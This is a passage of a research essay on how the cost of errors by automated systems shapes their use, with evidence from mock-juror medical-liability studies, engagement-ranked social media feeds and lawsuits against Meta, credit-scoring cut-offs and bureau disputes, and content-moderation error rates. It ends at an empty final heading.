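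Tontrup and Sprigman found in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* that some people will give up time to involve a machine. In their dictator game, participants divided $10 with a stranger and could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, which made the experiment take much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the stranger less. Some of them might have given less anyway, since participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT. But people who generally care more about others were more likely to involve it, which suggests that they were trying to ease their guilt.

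Putting a person in charge of correcting the machine may not help if that person gains from its mistakes. In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that participants in this position took advantage of a machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them.

### Mock jurors and doctors who overrule AI

Professionals also have to think about how a court would judge them. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to imagine they were jurors. In the scenario, an AI system recommends either the standard dose of a cancer drug or one five times as large. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

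Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and don't use juries in these cases. Higher ratings mean less risk of liability:

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
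|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against AI advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against AI advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, AI support for a doctor's choice of dose raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by only 0.68 points. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the same pattern appeared in 2023, but it was much weaker, with AI support raising ratings by 0.42 points among American adults. Jurors may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways.

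Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, 56 per cent sided with the patient if the scenario didn't mention AI. The figure was 50 per cent if AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75 per cent if AI had found it. When both the radiologist and AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often AI wrongly clears a scan cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

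The way a radiologist uses the system also affects how jurors judge liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers with 282 mock jurors. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. This fell to 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

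Expected blame therefore gives doctors a reason to follow AI once a hospital has installed it. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a patient has a bleed, and that missing one would lead to a trial over $1 million. Based on the jurors' percentages, doing nothing has an expected cost of $56 without AI and $75 if AI has flagged the scan. If another test takes $60 worth of the radiologist's time, the radiologist has a financial reason to order it only when AI has flagged the scan, even though they think the risk to the patient is the same. One of the researchers points out that the patient bears the anxiety and discomfort of an unnecessary test. Unlike a human supervisor who absorbs the blame for a machine, the radiologist can avoid blame by deferring to it.

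The same percentages could discourage a hospital from buying the system. If AI had flagged more than about a quarter of the bleeds that radiologists still missed, the average missed bleed would be harder to defend than it was without AI. But a good system should reduce the number of misses, so the hospital's total risk could still fall.

Mock jurors' decisions are an imperfect guide to real verdicts. Mock jurors read a short written case and decide alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial, although the verdict lawyers expect influences the settlement.

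### Paying for the machine's errors

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied people who bore the cost of AI errors themselves. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They could then pay to use the tool on new diagrams, and they earned 50 cents each time it succeeded. On average they offered 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

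If the tool had kept failing at the rate participants had seen, each use would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. That is a drop of 20 cents, but participants' offers fell by only 6 cents. Even people who bear the whole loss may therefore react weakly to errors, which limits how much their reactions can differ from those of people who bear none of it.

A direct test could combine this design with that of Feier and colleagues. Participants would choose between their own answers and an algorithm's, and the experimenter would decide at random whether they or a stranger lost money when the answer was wrong. Reliably detecting a 10-point difference in delegation would take about 390 people in each group, five times as many as Feier and colleagues had. Another version could test the effect of liability by making some participants compensate the stranger. The mock-juror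 study described earlier, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, did not test this.

Such a result would still be limited evidence of how a company would decide. Participants in the die-roll task could gain about 25 cents by cheating, while a firm choosing hiring software may have millions at stake, so guilt may matter less. A committee can also spread responsibility among its members without a machine. But firms make these decisions repeatedly, so they could learn to exploit a leniency that students facing the choice once did not foresee.

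The public may be less forgiving of a company than of a fellow student. An earlier version of Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) describes a jump in Lufthansa's ticket prices after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system, but this did little to calm the public. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

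## Recommender systems: feed experiments, company research and trials

In the die-roll experiments, people who set a dial to "maximize profit" did not have to ask for a lie. Social media companies make a similar choice. Their recommender systems select the posts each user sees, and the companies decide what those systems should maximise. Most have chosen engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. The companies earn money from engagement, while users and outsiders bear much of the harm a feed may do, so recommenders are a natural place to look for the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

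### How a feed ranks posts

When somebody opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts and predicts what the user would do with each one. It combines the predictions into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

*score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ*

Each *p* is a prediction, such as the probability of a click or a reply, or the expected watch time. Each *w* is a weight the company chooses. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

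The code that Twitter published that month included its weights. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5 and a report to the moderators for −369. The example below applies those weights to two posts, with invented probabilities:

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.185 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 4% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.51 |

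The insult wins easily, although fewer people like it and some report it. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who see the insult later wish they hadn't, compared with 10 per cent for the photo. The formula measures that regret only through reports and a "show less often" button. If the company subtracted 0.7 times the probability of regret from each score, the photo would win by 0.115 to 0.09. But to predict regret, the company would have to survey many users, whereas it gets data on clicks and replies for free.

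### Errors that cost the platform money

Suppose a platform shows an advertisement after every five posts and earns 1 cent from each advertisement. A boring post that makes one reader in 20 close the app 50 posts early costs the platform half a cent, on average, each time it appears. The platform gains the same amount from an infuriating post that makes one reader in 20 scroll through another 50 posts, even if all of those readers later wish they had stopped sooner.

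Regretted use is an internality, a harm that users do to themselves, and it may be large. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) estimated from an experiment with American smartphone users that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. If advertising revenue is proportional to use, a platform that eliminated those problems would lose almost a third of that revenue.

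When a feed harms a teenager, the teenager and the family bear most of the loss. The company loses revenue only if the teenager uses the app less, and an unhappy teenager may use it more. Any hostility the feed creates between political groups is partly an externality, because it also affects people who have never opened the app.

A feed can become unpleasant enough to hurt the company. Users who regularly regret the time they spend on it may eventually leave, though they rarely report which posts drove them away, and advertisers may leave too. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half, after many companies stopped advertising there. But when more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, its revenue for that quarter still grew by 22 per cent, because most of its millions of advertisers were small businesses that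 kept advertising. Advertisers therefore seem to set only a loose limit on how unpleasant a feed can get.

### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people the tweets they said they wanted. For each of 806 users in February 2023, they collected the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all the tweets in random order.

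Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones over the algorithm's picks, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

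Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. The company's measure of success therefore improved while users got political tweets they liked less. But users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, which suggests that engagement is an acceptable guide to what people want on most subjects.

The researchers then built a third feed from the tweets each user had asked to see more of. It was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's ranking. Giving users what they ask for could therefore reduce an internality while leaving much of the externality in place. The test was limited because the third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user.

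Other experiments have found similar gaps. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news posts in the order they wanted. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered ones did. In an experiment around an election, described by Northwestern University (2026), ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the vote and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with a chronological feed. A more varied feed exposed people to less toxic content, and they still enjoyed the platform.

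### What a platform loses by demoting hostile posts

If hostile posts bring in money, a platform that demotes them loses revenue, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured that loss in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* by randomly hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The experiment had 742 participants, according to a co-author's account in ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025).

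Hiding toxic content reduced the time people spent on the platforms and the number of advertisements they saw. This seems to be partly because toxic posts make people curious. Participants also wrote posts that were less toxic, and they moved some of their time to platforms where the researchers had hidden nothing. A company may therefore lose users to its competitors if it is the only one hiding toxic content.

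Later experiments found smaller or mixed costs. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 American election campaign. A browser extension sent each user's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. For a week, the extension moved posts with at least four of those signs down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

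People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer such posts also reduced anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but surveys after the experiment found no lasting effect on emotions.

The early version of the study found no significant change in time spent on X. In the version that *Science* published in 2025, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, although they engaged with a slightly larger share of what they saw, according to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*. In the early version, hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones, which suggests that X could demote the hostile posts with fairly little loss of engagement if it kept the rest.

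*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The experiment randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. One alternative demoted insults and promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from credible sources. Together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12 seconds, while time on X rose by 19 seconds.

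These effects are small, and the extension could change feeds only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. Participants also rated their experience slightly worse. Still, the result for X is a problem for a simple version of the hypothesis. If X can reduce hostility and also get users to spend more time on it, its failure to do so can't be due to the cost. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, argues that we shouldn't assume platforms have already found every change that would benefit both business and society. A company that gains nothing from lower hostility has little reason to search for such changes, so CARE could be true even where improvement costs the company nothing.

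### Switching the algorithm on and off

Earlier research had suggested that ranking barely affects political views. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. Other experiments in the project reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources. In the results, published in 2023, people with chronological feeds used the platforms less, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

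Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views.

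The researchers found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the ranking off. The Meta participants had already used ranked feeds for years, so a few months without ranking may have come too late to undo its effects. Such an effect resembles Acemoglu and Lensman's case of a technology whose damage remains after people stop using it. But a shift in political opinion is hard to count as an error, because people disagree about whether it is harmful.

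### Whether feeds make people unhappy

Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found any effect of ranking on wellbeing. Both compared one version of a feed with another, so they couldn't tell whether people would be happier without social media. Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in wellbeing, of about 0.09 standard deviations (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020).

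All of these experiments studied adults, whereas the American lawsuits mostly concern children. A null result among adults who chose to join a study is weak evidence about a 12-year-old who can't stop scrolling at night. We also can't infer what feeds do to the average teenager from a jury's finding about one young woman.

Many people value their feeds even when they would rather the product didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram if everyone else at their university gave up the app too. They apparently used the apps partly because they didn't want to be left out.

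That result is some of the best evidence for AMOUNT in this field. A company concludes that its product is valuable because a user would demand $59 to leave, even though the same user might be better off if the product didn't exist. But the result concerns whole apps, and a chronological TikTok might have trapped students just as well.

### What company documents contain

Companies have run far larger experiments than academics can, but most of what the public knows about them comes from people in conflict with the companies. Facebook employees spoke to the *New York Times* in 2020. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to American regulators and the *Wall Street Journal*. In November 2025, school districts and other plaintiffs suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google quoted more documents in a court filing.

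Four proposed changes appear in this material:

| Proposed change | What staff found or expected | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Demote posts that users would call "bad for the world" | Fewer such posts, but people opened Facebook less often | Adopted a weaker version |
| Stop promoting posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares | Less misinformation | Limited it to politics and health at first |
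| Stop counting angry reactions in the ranking | Less misinformation and violence, with no loss of activity | Cut the weight to zero in 2020, after three years |
| Make teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default | A loss of about 1.5 million teenage users a year | Did so for new users under 16 in 2021 and for most teenagers in 2024 |

The first change is close to the regret weight in the earlier example. Facebook could evidently measure the problem, because it had surveyed users and trained a system to predict which posts they would think were bad for the world. It then weakened the demotion because people were opening the app less often. According to a 2020 memo, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not extend the reshare change if it significantly reduced the company's measure of engagement.

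A company can be slow to fix a recommender system even when the fix does it little harm. In 2017, Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and some employees warned early on that this would favour posts that made people angry. When the company finally stopped counting angry reactions, people used Facebook as much as before.

In a 2019 slide, Instagram said that the app made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that for 11 of the 12 difficulties surveyed, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. According to the 2025 filing, Meta stopped an internal study called Project Mercury after it found that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

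Litigants chose these documents to win their cases. A plaintiff who wants to prove that a company ignored a harm will file a memo rejecting a fix and leave out any approving one. Facebook has also made changes that reduced engagement. Zuckerberg said in January 2018 that showing fewer viral videos had cut time spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. The documents show that the company sometimes put engagement ahead of fixing known problems, but not how often.

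Companies may stop studying the harm their recommender systems cause, because the findings can be used as evidence against them in court. A higher risk of lawsuits can therefore discourage the research as well as the harm.

### How the plaintiffs reached a jury

To get around Section 230 immunity, the plaintiffs in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, sued over the platforms' design instead of users' posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled that the immunity covers publishing decisions but not design decisions, so the plaintiffs could still challenge design choices such as beauty filters, weak age checks and the pursuit of engagement (Hilbert, 2026, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*).

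A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), brought by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her videos of people choking themselves. The court held that a platform's recommendations are its own expression, so the immunity doesn't apply to them. Other appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

*K.G.M.* was the first case of this kind to reach a jury. The plaintiff is a young woman who says she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. In 2026, the jury found both companies liable, found that they had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and awarded her compensatory and punitive damages. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge refused to overturn the award. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found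 it to blame* (2026), and YouTube appealed a few days later.

At its 2024 revenue, Meta takes in $6 million in about 20 minutes. The threat comes from the other claims, which Hilbert counts as about 10,000 individual injury cases and nearly 800 from school districts. If every individual plaintiff won $6 million, the total would be $60 billion, almost as much as Meta's entire 2024 profit. Many would lose or settle for much less, and other companies would share the cost, but the risk is still large enough to affect how a company designs its products.

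The claims by state governments have cost far more so far. A trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, and a lawyer for more than two dozen states told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to children. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. Eight days later the company settled with 47 states for about $17 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, put the maximum at $16.8 billion based on court records, while Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* cites state officials for $17.1 billion.

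Jury selection began in Los Angeles on 28 October in a case against Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) describes it as only the second trial over youth social media addiction with individual plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that features such as endless scrolling kept them hooked, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

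A settlement of $17 billion is roughly a quarter of Meta's profit for 2024. Spread over the ten years since Instagram began ranking its feed in 2016, it comes to $1.7 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue. Even if Meta had foreseen the settlement in 2016, it would probably still have ranked the feed, though it might have treated teenagers differently.

### Whether the products changed

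The settlement requires Meta to add child-safety measures. *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes the changes to Instagram and Facebook as sweeping. Meta agreed to them as part of ending the case, so they show that legal pressure can change a product, but it is too early to know whether they will reduce harm.

Instagram introduced its restricted accounts for teenagers in September 2024, before any verdict and 11 months after dozens of states sued. That timing fits CARE, especially since staff had recommended private accounts five years earlier. Instagram was also under pressure from worried parents and from new rules in Britain and the European Union.

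A sharper test compares the harms that became expensive for platforms with those that didn't. The lawsuits made harm to teenagers costly, while nobody has made a platform pay for hostility between adults. CARE therefore predicts safer products for teenagers and no similar effort on political hostility. Events so far match that prediction. In January 2025, four months after launching the teenage accounts, Meta announced it would start recommending more political posts again. But Meta also had reasons unrelated to liability to please the American government that was about to take office.

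The settlement could allow a better comparison. If its protections end at 18, researchers could compare the feeds of users just under and just over that age, before and after the changes. The two groups have similar interests and use the same apps, so if their feeds differed only after the changes, the settlement would be the likely cause.

### Why recommenders came early

Recommenders were among the first machine learning systems used on a vast scale. Amazon was recommending products to millions of customers in the late 1990s, and by 2016 Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter were ranking what people saw. ORDER predicts this, because the companies bore little of the harm.

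Plentiful data and easy checking explain the early deployment of recommender systems just as well as who bears the cost of errors. Every click shows whether the system's last guess was right, so users produce training data as they scroll. To check a new ranking, a company can show it to 1 per cent of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's within days. Few other uses of machine learning have had so much data or such quick tests.

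The advertisements on the same pages are evidence against ORDER. Search engines and social networks also began using machine learning early to predict which advertisements people would click. A platform that earns money per click gets nothing when that prediction is wrong, so it bears a large share of the cost of the error. Companies still built advertising and recommender systems at around the same time, and plentiful click data is a simpler explanation for both than the firm bearing a small share of the cost of errors.

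Recommenders fit CARE much better. Checking is easy only for errors that appear in the click data, and those are mostly the errors that cost the company money. Detecting regret or harm takes surveys and long studies, so companies may neglect these errors partly because they are hard to measure, as the checking explanation implies. The "bad for the world" experiment suggests that this isn't the whole reason, because Facebook had already done the measurement and still chose a weaker fix to protect its own metrics.

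Outside audits suggest that many errors remain. Hilbert cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits, which found that about 8 to 10 per cent of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. "Potentially harmful" is a broad category, and auditors tend to look where they expect problems. To support CARE, an audit would also have to show that errors that harm users and outsiders persist longer than errors that cost the platform money.

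## Credit scoring and content moderation: who pays for each kind of error

With credit scoring and content moderation, we can make that comparison within a single system. A lender's scoring model can approve someone who then defaults, or reject someone who would have repaid. A platform's moderation system can leave a harmful post up, or remove a harmless one. In each case the same firm makes both errors with the same technology, so differences in capability explain less than they do when we compare cars with hospitals.

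### The lender's cut-off

A scoring model estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default, and the lender refuses to lend above some cut-off. Suppose a default costs the lender $1,000 and a repaid loan earns it $100. On average, a loan then brings in

*100(1 − p) − 1,000p*

This is positive only if *p* is below 100/1,100, or 9.1 per cent. An applicant with a 15 per cent risk gets no loan, although 85 in 100 such people would repay. The lender gives up a $100 margin on each of those 85. The applicant may have to borrow at a higher rate elsewhere, or do without a car they need to get to work.

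Now suppose the lender also had to pay $200 for every applicant it rejected who would have repaid. Rejecting someone would cost it *200(1 − p)* on average, so it would lend whenever

*100(1 − p) − 1,000p > −200(1 − p)*

The cut-off rises to 300/1,300, or 23.1 per cent. Everyone with a risk between 9.1 and 23.1 per cent now gets a loan, although the model is no more accurate than before.

Defaults also hurt borrowers, through fees and a damaged credit record, so the higher cut-off may be too high. If a rejection costs a good applicant $200 and a default costs the borrower $500, the best cut-off for lender and borrowers together is 300/1,800, or 16.7 per cent. The lender's cut-off of 9.1 per cent is still too strict, but some of the people it turns away are better off without the loan.

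### Rejected applicants leave no data

No lender pays such a charge, and a court could hardly impose one, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. Lenders see defaults and repayments only on the loans they make.

This gap also misleads the lender about how well its own model works. A lender trains and tests the model on people it has already accepted, who are safer than the average applicant. In a simulation by Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, testing on accepted borrowers suggested that 1.4 per cent of the loans the model approved would go bad, but the figure among new applicants was 21 per cent.

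The researchers could also use real loans, because the online lender Monedo, where several of them had worked, had approved some applicants at random. Such data are rare, probably because they are expensive. In the example above, if 30 per cent of randomly approved applicants defaulted, the lender would lose $230,000 on 1,000 loans. Monedo normally rejected 60 to 80 per cent of applicants. The researchers compared ten ways of training a model, and the worst was to assume that everyone Monedo had rejected would have defaulted. Many of those people would therefore probably have repaid.

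Lenders have some reason to look for rejected applicants who would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a better method of testing could raise profits by about 8 per cent. But lenders benefit only from finding those who would have been profitable, which in the example means applicants with a true default risk below 9.1 per cent. They gain nothing from counting applicants with a 15 per cent risk, even though most of them would have repaid.

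### Scores that are less accurate for some groups

An inaccurate score can make a lender reject safe applicants without any change in the cut-off. Suppose a lender rejects anyone whose risk of default is above 9.1 per cent, and half of a group has a 2 per cent risk while the other half has a 20 per cent risk. With an accurate score, the lender approves the safer half. If the score can't tell the two halves apart, everyone looks like an 11 per cent risk, and the lender rejects them all.

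Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found a milder version of this problem in the United States, using the credit records of 50 million people. A widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less well for mortgage applicants with low incomes or from minority groups. To estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, the researchers checked whether they had defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Banks also lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve local communities, so the researchers used those extra loans to see whether applicants near the cut-off repaid.

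The gap in accuracy between groups came more from thin data than from badly built models. Training a separate model for each group barely helped, while differences in credit files, such as fewer loans or shorter histories, explained about half of the gap. People with thin files are more likely to be refused a loan, which keeps their files thin the next time they apply. Blattner and Nelson estimate that equally accurate scores could shrink the gap in mortgage approval rates by up to half.

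This result fits the data explanation better than the hypothesis. A lender that can't recognise a safe borrower loses a profitable loan, so it wants better scores too.

Some lenders have found such borrowers by using machine learning and more data. *Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022) studied a large American online lender and found that a traditional model would have been 70 per cent more likely to reject its borrowers. Those who gained most had low scores and short credit histories but rarely defaulted. The lender supplied both the data and the traditional model, so the comparison may be biased in its favour. Blattner and Nelson cite other research suggesting that more flexible models can reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. In either case, the lender is seeking profitable loans and widens access only to applicants who meet its own cut-off.

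### Mistakes in credit files

Sometimes a credit-scoring model works properly but the credit file it uses is wrong. Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and sell them to lenders. A lender may lose money if a file omits a default, and a consumer may be refused a mortgage if the file includes a stranger's debt. Lenders are the bureaus' customers, while consumers can't opt out.

The best-known audit of credit reports dates back to 2012, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on about 1,000 consumers who had reviewed their own files. One in four found an error that might affect their score, according to *Reporting on credit reports* (2013), a summary of the study. One in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and for about one in 20, the corrections changed a score by more than 25 points. The FTC had the company behind the FICO score rescore the files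 to measure these changes.

The audit was much better at finding errors that hurt consumers than errors that hurt lenders, because a participant whose file omitted a default had little reason to dispute the omission. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC found that most participants with an unresolved dispute still believed their file was wrong.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024, and 88 per cent were about credit reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). These numbers don't measure how often credit files are wrong. Some firms charge people to dispute accurate records for them, and the CFPB also mentions AI tools that act on consumers' behalf.

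### Duties to explain and correct

In the United States, a lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons. If it relied on a credit report, it must also name the bureau. The consumer can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, which the bureau normally has to investigate within 30 days.

European Union law gives people a right to have wrong data about them corrected, and restricts important decisions made entirely by machines. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data. Since 20 November 2026, consumer credit rules have also let applicants ask for a human to review the decision if the lender assessed them automatically.

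These duties can help someone whose file contains a stranger's debt, but they do little for an applicant who was rated a 15 per cent default risk and would have repaid. The lender can truthfully explain that the applicant's credit history is too short, and the file contains no error to correct.

Even simple corrections can be hard to obtain. ProPublica describes a Colorado accountant, Rebecca Sheppard, whose credit score fell by about 85 points over a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. The loan's account manager confirmed in writing that Sheppard wasn't responsible, but all three big American bureaus refused to remove the loan from her credit report. In 2021 one of them, TransUnion, had 171 people to respond to disputes over 38 million items, which would have left about half a minute per item if they had handled each one by hand. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

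### When the regulator withdrew

The threat of penalties for ignoring such complaints weakened in February 2025, when the Trump administration halted most of the CFPB's work. ProPublica compared how the bureaus responded to complaints before and after. Experian resolved nearly 20 per cent in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1 per cent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate didn't fall in the same way. Just before the change of administration, it had agreed to pay $15 million and reform its handling of disputes under a binding order.

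Experian and TransUnion say many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion says it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to a different team. But an increase in bogus complaints can't explain the whole change. If complaints to Experian had doubled and all the extra ones had been bogus, its rate would have fallen from 20 to 10 per cent, not to less than 1. The same credit repair firms could also complain to Equifax.

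Changes in record keeping may explain some of the difference, since the CFPB says the bureaus haven't reported their responses uniformly. The order against Equifax also didn't specifically cover complaints sent through the CFPB. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for CARE, because the three companies sell nearly the same product, and the two that no longer had much to fear from the regulator corrected fewer of the errors that harm consumers.

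### Wrongful removals and missed posts

When a platform removes a harmless post, the person who posted it loses an audience and sometimes an income. When it leaves a harmful post up, readers and the people the post targets are harmed. The platform loses little from either error unless users leave, advertisers object or a government intervenes. A lender always pays for defaults, but which moderation error costs a platform more depends heavily on law and politics.

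*Precision* is the share of removals that were correct, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed. Wrongful removals lower precision, and missed posts lower recall. Large platforms have to report both for their automated systems under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for the second half of 2025:

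| Platform | Precision | Recall | Wrongful removals per 100 removals | Missed posts per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% | 4 | 89 |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% | 3 | 36 |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 2 | 6 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. If 96 of Facebook's 100 removals are correct and those 96 are only 52 per cent of the rule-breaking posts, there must be 185 such posts in total, and Facebook has missed 89 of them.

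Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100 per cent, which is true but uninformative. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a system that never removes anything is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Comparisons between platforms are unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found problems in the reporting of all eight platforms they studied. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' posts and 99.96 per cent for advertisements. A gap that large more likely comes from two different methods of calculation than from YouTube looking after its advertisers first.

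Meta's worldwide figures are worse than its European ones. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 is a mistake. The European figures cover only automated systems, which may explain the difference. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) stresses that the company wrongly removes less than 0.1 per cent of everything people post. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and even 0.01 per cent of 200 billion would be 20 million wrong removals.

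Meta estimates how often people see the posts it misses. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 per cent of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.15 to 0.16 per cent two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the rise to world events. Both kinds of estimate depend on the judgement of Meta's own reviewers, and the company has said that retraining them changed some results.

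### What appeals can establish

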